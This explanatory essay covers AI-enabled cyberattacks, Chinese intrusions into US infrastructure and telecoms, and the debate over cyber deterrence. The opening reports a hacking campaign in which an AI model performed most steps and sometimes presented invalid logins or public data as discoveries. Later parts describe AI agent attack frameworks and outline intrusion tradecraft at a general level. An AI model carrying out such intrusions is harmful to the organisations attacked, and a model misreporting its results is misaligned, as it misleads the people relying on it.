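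Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation. The model completed many routine steps faster than human hackers could. Its output sometimes included login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which kept the campaign from being fully autonomous. A group that tries 30 targets can tolerate many such errors because it needs only a few successes.

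Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the hackers were using its service, which gave it a record that nobody has for most attacks. In February, CNAS (2026), the think tank Fick once led, pointed out that the US government "has no systematic way" to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities or from conventional methods. Exact figures for AI's share of attacks therefore deserve caution, including the 84% of ransomware attacks in the report that CBS News covered. Identifying AI's role will get harder as attackers run open-weight models on their own machines.

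Less precise evidence has accumulated quickly in late 2026. Google reported in November that hackers had used an AI hacking tool in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. DiMolfetta wrote that Google found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyze stolen information and spread through networks. A week later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was seeing a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). It described the attacks as fast and cheap, and pointed to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets attackers delegate the steps of an intrusion to AI agents.

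On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and international partners issued guidance on defending against these frameworks. Switzerland, Italy and Germany put out similar alerts. All of them described familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). Defenses against these attacks already exist, but a company that used to have days to notice an intruder may now have much less time, and AI agents may attack organizations that human hackers would have ignored as too small.

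### Critical infrastructure

In February 2026, former officials and security experts told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) that a major AI-enabled cyberattack was coming. Their scenarios ranged from a carefully targeted attack on utilities to criminals losing control of their own AI agents.

Six months later, US agencies warned of an "active threat" to water, food and energy systems. Hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* (Starks, 2026) reported that this could be a first. The warning shifted concern from espionage to machinery, where a wrong command can have physical effects. Writing a script for industrial equipment used to require specialized knowledge, and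 AI reduces the need for it, even if the script does nothing an expert could not have done before. This is much closer to what Risch had feared than to anything Fick discussed in reply.

The US government also wants AI to help protect these systems. In September, Cairncross spoke about using it to defend critical infrastructure, but he urged chief executives to keep track of how their companies were using AI agents (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). An agent that guards a power company's network needs extensive access to it, so the company could be harmed if an attacker takes over the agent or the agent makes a serious mistake.

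### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Scholars have answered Beinart's question more directly than Fick did. Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work on the war in Ukraine found most cyber operations inconsequential, argues in *Deception and Detection* (2025) that AI favors defense. An attacker has to deceive people and machines without being noticed, while a defender has to detect the deception amid a mass of ordinary activity. He argues that AI is better suited to the defender's task because it is good at recognizing patterns and less good at the creative work of deceiving an alert opponent.

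The mistakes in the campaign Anthropic described give this argument some support, because an attacker who relies on a model's false claims wastes time and risks discovery. The 2026 alerts are harder to reconcile with Maschmeyer's argument. If ordinary methods still work against poorly defended networks, attackers can benefit from AI without creative deception, by running those methods faster and against more targets.

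CNAS reached a different conclusion by asking who would adopt AI sooner. It accepted that agents could help defenders detect intrusions and respond faster, but expected attackers to move first because they are more willing to take risks and accept collateral damage. Unlike a criminal gang, a hospital has to make sure that a security agent won't shut down the hospital's own equipment. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), also published by CNAS, had already covered the subject at greater length. At the Aspen Cyber Summit in November 2026, Konstanze Frischen of Aspen Digital said that AI had "supercharged" offense but also strengthened defense (Aspen Digital, *2026 Aspen Cyber Summit*, 2026).

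In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked separately at the ways AI could change cyber conflict. He found no single answer, because some of them help attackers and others help defenders. This position seems the most convincing on present evidence. A large software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before releasing a product. A small water utility may depend on old controllers that it cannot easily take offline to update, and for that utility AI is mostly a threat.

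The difference between those two cases also affects what governments should do. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, published in mid-2026, urged every business that uses software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months, and urged the federal government to work with companies to decide which vulnerabilities to patch first. More than 100,000 flaws are recorded each year, and attackers exploit only one or two in every hundred, so a small utility would probably get more protection from a short, reliable list of urgent repairs than from another tool for finding flaws.

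## Chinese intrusions and the case for deterrence, 2023 to 2026

Chinese intruders were inside the networks of American utilities years before US agencies warned about AI-generated scripts. In May 2023, CISA and its partners disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored intruders, known as Volt Typhoon, had pre-positioned in US critical infrastructure, meaning they had gained hidden access to networks in order to disrupt them later, for example in a war. Amy McAuliffe and James Mulvenon, in Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026), expect historians to treat that disclosure as the point when the Chinese cyber threat matured. A month before it, Fick had told reporters that the United States was failing to deter its adversaries in cyberspace.

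### How Volt Typhoon worked

The fullest public description of the intrusions came on 7 February 2024 in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which the agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and partners in four allied countries. The intruders first studied a target's network, security measures and key IT staff. They usually got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a router or firewall, and then looked for an administrator's password. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

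The intruders used an administrator's account to reach the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. It keeps everyone's passwords in scrambled form, in a file that Windows locks while the server is running, so the intruders had Windows take a snapshot of the disk and copied the file from that. They then probably cracked the passwords on their own computers, where the victim could not see them guessing.

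Security specialists call this approach "living off the land". The intruders relied on built-in system tools and real employees' accounts, so there was little malicious software for a scanner to find. They also deleted selected log entries. In some networks they kept their access for at least five years.

The US agencies confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater, on the mainland and in territories including Guam. Some victims were small, poorly secured organizations that served larger ones or important locations. The intruders often tried to get from office computers to the systems that run physical equipment, sometimes by testing default passwords. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

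The agencies had "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon's purpose was disruption, although they reported no case in which the group had disrupted anything. They inferred the purpose from its choice of targets and its behavior. A water company holds few secrets worth stealing, and after taking the passwords the intruders did little except explore the network. They also came back for new passwords, and at one victim they probably copied the password file from three domain controllers over four years.

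Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, urged general caution about such inferences in Lostri, Cary and Patja's podcast *Can Chinese Cyber Operations Be Deterred, with Dakota Cary* (2024). Analysts tend to credit intruders who wait for months with patience, but the intruders may just be waiting for another department to handle paperwork. Bureaucracy could explain a long delay, but not why Volt Typhoon kept its passwords current or tried to reach control systems, and Cary accepted that the group was preparing for attacks. So did Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, who told The Record that the operation was "not intended for espionage".

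### What Salt Typhoon took

Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-linked intruders who spied through telecommunications companies, became publicly known in October 2024. On 4 December, Anne Neuberger said the campaign had affected at least eight US telecom companies and dozens of countries (Fortune, 2024). By 27 December she had added a ninth company, which officials identified after the government told companies how to hunt for the intruders (Fortune, 2024). The first count therefore depended partly on how thoroughly companies had searched.

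The hackers took records of when, where and with whom people communicated, and in some cases the contents of calls and text messages. They reportedly targeted people linked to the presidential campaigns of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, according to 2LT. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted press reports suggesting that they had also gone after the systems telecom companies use for court-approved wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service with access to those systems could learn which of its agents the FBI is listening to.

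Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile were among the victims. In *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon*, Simmons (2025) put the number of subscribers at 397.1 million. This is more than the population of the United States, so it must count subscriptions. It describes the size of the networks, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how many people the hackers spied on.

Salt Typhoon continued earlier Chinese spying on a larger scale. Former US intelligence official Laura Galante recalled in a statement to a House committee that Chinese hackers obtained the Social Security numbers of more than 21 million current and former federal employees in 2015, and read the communications of senior US officials who worked on China in 2023. Cary said that China's civilian intelligence service or its contractors typically do this kind of collection, while the army typically prepares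 attacks on infrastructure. The two jobs may overlap in practice, because someone who controls a phone company's routers in order to copy traffic may also be able to stop it.

### What Fick raised with China

Fick accompanied Secretary of State Antony Blinken to China for three days in April 2024. "We did speak about Volt Typhoon directly," he told reporters in San Francisco the next month, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon operation came up 'directly' in US-China talks, ambassador says*. By his account, Blinken made clear that putting American critical infrastructure at risk, especially civilian infrastructure, was dangerous, escalatory and unacceptable. The Americans raised the subject in a long session with Foreign Minister Wang Yi that covered many technology issues. President Biden also brought up Volt Typhoon with President Xi Jinping in April.

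American and Chinese officials held a separate meeting on AI risk and safety in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

Fick first told the reporters in San Francisco that Volt Typhoon's activity was a violation of the UN framework. He later withdrew that and said the activity "contravenes" the framework. "Violate" and "contravene" mean almost the same thing in ordinary English, but Fick explained that the government had been "a little bit more circumspect" about alleging a violation. He added that the activity "certainly violates the spirit of the framework".

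The caution makes sense because the framework combines binding international law with voluntary norms. A victim state has the right to answer a breach of the law with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but ignoring a voluntary norm mostly just draws criticism. The norms' wording is also a problem. The one closest to this case asks states not to intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. Volt Typhoon had gained the ability to do this but, as far as anyone has shown, had not done it. Fick therefore had to appeal to the framework's spirit, because its text does not clearly cover access that an intruder has not yet used.

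A clearer rule on pre-positioning looks unlikely. Lawfare described UN progress on applying international law to cyberspace as "glacial" and expected little better from the new UN body. That body also decides by consensus, so China can block any wording that plainly condemns pre-positioning. Fick told the Senate in November 2023 that the State Department was "not naive" about its adversaries' cooperation, according to The Washington Times (2023).

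In public, China called the Salt Typhoon accusations disinformation, and its officials usually blamed Volt Typhoon on a criminal group, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. The Volt Typhoon explanation is hard to believe, because criminals break into utilities to demand money and these intruders stayed for years without asking for any.

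In December 2024 Chinese officials took a different line in private, at a closed meeting in Geneva that The Wall Street Journal later reported on. Fick led the American delegation, according to CPO Magazine's *WSJ*. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military backing for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", and the Chinese officials never said that Beijing was responsible, though headlines such as SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* make the remarks sound firmer. A former US official called them "a tacit admission and a warning to the US about Taiwan", as quoted by Taiwan News. The story comes from unnamed people familiar with the meeting, and neither government had commented publicly when it appeared.

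If the Americans understood Wang correctly, China was using Volt Typhoon as a deterrent, to make the United States expect trouble at home if it defended Taiwan. Such a threat works only if the other side knows about it, which may be why Chinese officials hinted at something they had always denied. This reading also suggests that scolding Beijing for endangering civilian infrastructure would achieve little, since Beijing meant to endanger it.

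In January 2025 the United States sanctioned one Chinese individual and one cybersecurity company over Salt Typhoon. As he left office that month, Fick urged the incoming Trump administration, in an interview with Wired, not to cede ground to Russia and China in the global contest over technology.

Dartmouth reported that Fick, speaking there in November 2025, described a "very concerted cybersecurity campaign" in which China was stealing intellectual property, collecting personal data "to build a social graph of Americans", and establishing access to critical infrastructure. A social graph is a map of who knows whom, and the phone records that Salt Typhoon took would be ideal for making one, though Fick is not quoted as naming the group. His description of China's actions is accurate, but it may overstate how far they follow a single plan, since Cary argued that China's hacking organizations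 have different incentives. A policy that changes the army's behavior might have no effect on a company that steals turbine designs.

### Fick's argument for deterrence

Fick told the Defense Writers Group (2023) that the United States was "in a 25 year old deterrent hole". Adversaries had stolen intellectual property, interfered in elections, taken citizens' personal data and harassed journalists. He said they would never have done these things by physical means, but they expected to get away with doing them by computer, and did. He wanted the government to state more clearly what it would not accept and how it would respond, while keeping some ambiguity.

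The following year he told CyberScoop that he disagreed "pretty fundamentally" with people who thought deterrence did not apply in cyberspace. He argued that the people behind an attack have national or economic interests and weigh costs against benefits. If governments stop enforcing norms, attackers will keep testing them and "expand the box of what is tolerated".

He also ruled out one obvious kind of threat, saying in 2023 that "we should not be holding civilian infrastructure at risk" and that the United States didn't do it. He based this on the just war principles of proportionality and noncombatant immunity. He suggested that acceptable targets were military systems, military communications and the supply lines that support armed forces.

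This makes deterrence harder, since Washington cannot protect American water systems by threatening Chinese ones. It can threaten other responses, such as sanctions or an attack on a military network, but then Beijing has to guess the consequences of an intrusion. China could also cite Fick's list of legitimate targets to justify its own intrusions. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's assistant director for cyber, said Volt Typhoon had focused on infrastructure around the US Navy, particularly in island communities like Guam. A Chinese officer might call the ports and power stations there military supply lines. Under Fick's principles, cutting off water to a whole island to delay some ships would still be hard to call proportionate, but the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate targets is less clear than he made it sound.

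### The case against it

Attackers weigh the consequences of an intrusion, but the United States may be unable to make those consequences severe enough to deter them. Cary thought neither of the two usual ways of deterring an attack would stop Volt Typhoon's intrusions. The first is to defend so well that an attack looks pointless. He said this was at least a decade away for municipal water suppliers, which would have to hold off a military with tens of thousands of people working on the problem. The second is punishment. Employees of iSoon, a Chinese hacking contractor, bragged about American indictments in leaked chats, so public shaming does not seem to frighten them.

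Cary also compared the army's hackers to people who build missiles. Their job is to give Chinese leaders options, whether or not anyone intends to use them soon. He thought it was more useful to work out when in a crisis China would decide to attack, because the United States might influence that decision. The distinction between preparing an attack and deciding to launch it is the best answer to the dispute. Fick's point about human judgment is persuasive when applied to a leader deciding whether to cut off American electricity, but much weaker when applied to an officer ordered to keep a password working. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto likewise set out to explain when cyber deterrence succeeds and when it fails.

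Espionage is even harder to deter. Cary saw no clear way for any government to do it, because the payoff is so high. The United States also spies on its adversaries' communications, and according to the Wall Street Journal's account of the Geneva meeting, American officials saw Volt Typhoon as an unacceptable provocation but Salt Typhoon as closer to ordinary spying. Risky Business' *Why America Needs Its Own Salt Typhoon* argued that Washington should run a similar campaign if it was not doing so already. That might produce useful intelligence, but it would hardly persuade China to stop. Fick's deterrent hole included the theft of citizens' personal data, which is the behavior that threats are least likely to change.

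The Trump administration criticized its predecessors for doing too little. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Warns China of Cyber Retaliation Over Infrastructure Hacks* reports that Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, called earlier administrations "hesitant" at the RSA Conference in 2025. He compared Volt Typhoon to a foreign military packing explosives around buildings and warned, "If you come and do this to us, we'll punch back." He said that letting an adversary hack you without a response "sets a norm".

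Fick had already said much of this. The hole he described was 25 years old in 2023, so it dates to the 1990s and spans presidents of both parties, and his worry about an expanding box matches Bulazel's about norms. Bulazel was in some ways less hopeful than Fick. He called deterring cyberattacks "very difficult" and put more weight on weakening attackers once they had started.

The Biden administration also took some action. In September 2024 it announced that it had disrupted a network of hijacked devices belonging to Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group. Leatherman's later account of the operation appears in The Record's *NSA*. The FBI took control of the network, and the Chinese company behind it fought back for a weekend, apparently without knowing whom it was fighting. When the FBI put up a page identifying itself, the hackers destroyed their own infrastructure. This is a small example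 of what Fick described, people changing their minds when they learned who their opponent was. However, the hackers gave up only one set of equipment, and there is no indication in his account that they stopped hacking.

Stronger language has not yet produced a clear change either. In December 2024, Mulvenon told senators that the deterrence "hole" was getting deeper, using the same image as Fick (Mulvenon, 2024, *Strategic and Operational Concerns Raised by the SALT TYPHOON Intrusions*). In August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. That campaign had gone on for years and also targeted critical infrastructure (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US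 critical infrastructure*). In September, *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concluded that the United States still had no credible deterrent. Some American retaliation may be secret, but the public evidence supports their conclusion.

### Has the threat receded?

In July 2025 the NSA's Kristina Walter told a conference in New York that Volt Typhoon had "really failed" in its effort to stay hidden in American networks for a very long time. After the 2024 advisory, owners of critical infrastructure told the government they had found signs of the intruders and needed help. Leatherman said the publicity had forced Chinese hackers to abandon methods that used to work.

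Walter did not give details, and her claim is difficult to check because investigators cannot count the intruders they miss. This group had gone unnoticed in some networks for five years. She also said the failure had sent China "back to the drawing board", which implies that China would try again with better methods. The operation exposed in 2023 and 2024 probably lost much of its value, but Chinese intruders may still be inside American utilities' networks.

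On 8 September 2026 Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, said of Salt Typhoon that "the risk is still high", according to AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director*. He added that both China and Iran threatened critical infrastructure, including electricity and water. Walter had spoken more than a year earlier about a different group and did not mention Salt Typhoon, so his warning does not contradict what she said. Both gave little public evidence.

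Exposure would hurt Volt Typhoon more because hidden access to a power company is useful only if it lasts until a war begins. A company that finds and removes the intruders takes away nearly everything they gained, whereas spies keep whatever they have already copied. Telecom networks are also harder to clear of intruders. Senator Mark Warner said that replacing old and vulnerable equipment could cost the companies tens of billions of dollars.

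The progress against Volt Typhoon has come more from detection than from fear of punishment. Cary was probably right that a small water utility cannot hold off the Chinese army alone, but the NSA and FBI could tell many utilities at once what to look for. Ellis similarly said that nobody would expect a power plant to build its own missile defenses. Ferren and colleagues made four recommendations in September 2026, only one of which was to impose costs on Chinese operations. The others were to develop a shared picture of Chinese campaigns, make networks more resilient, and rebuild the federal government's capacity, which the Trump administration had planned to reduce by dismissing cybersecurity workers in 2025.
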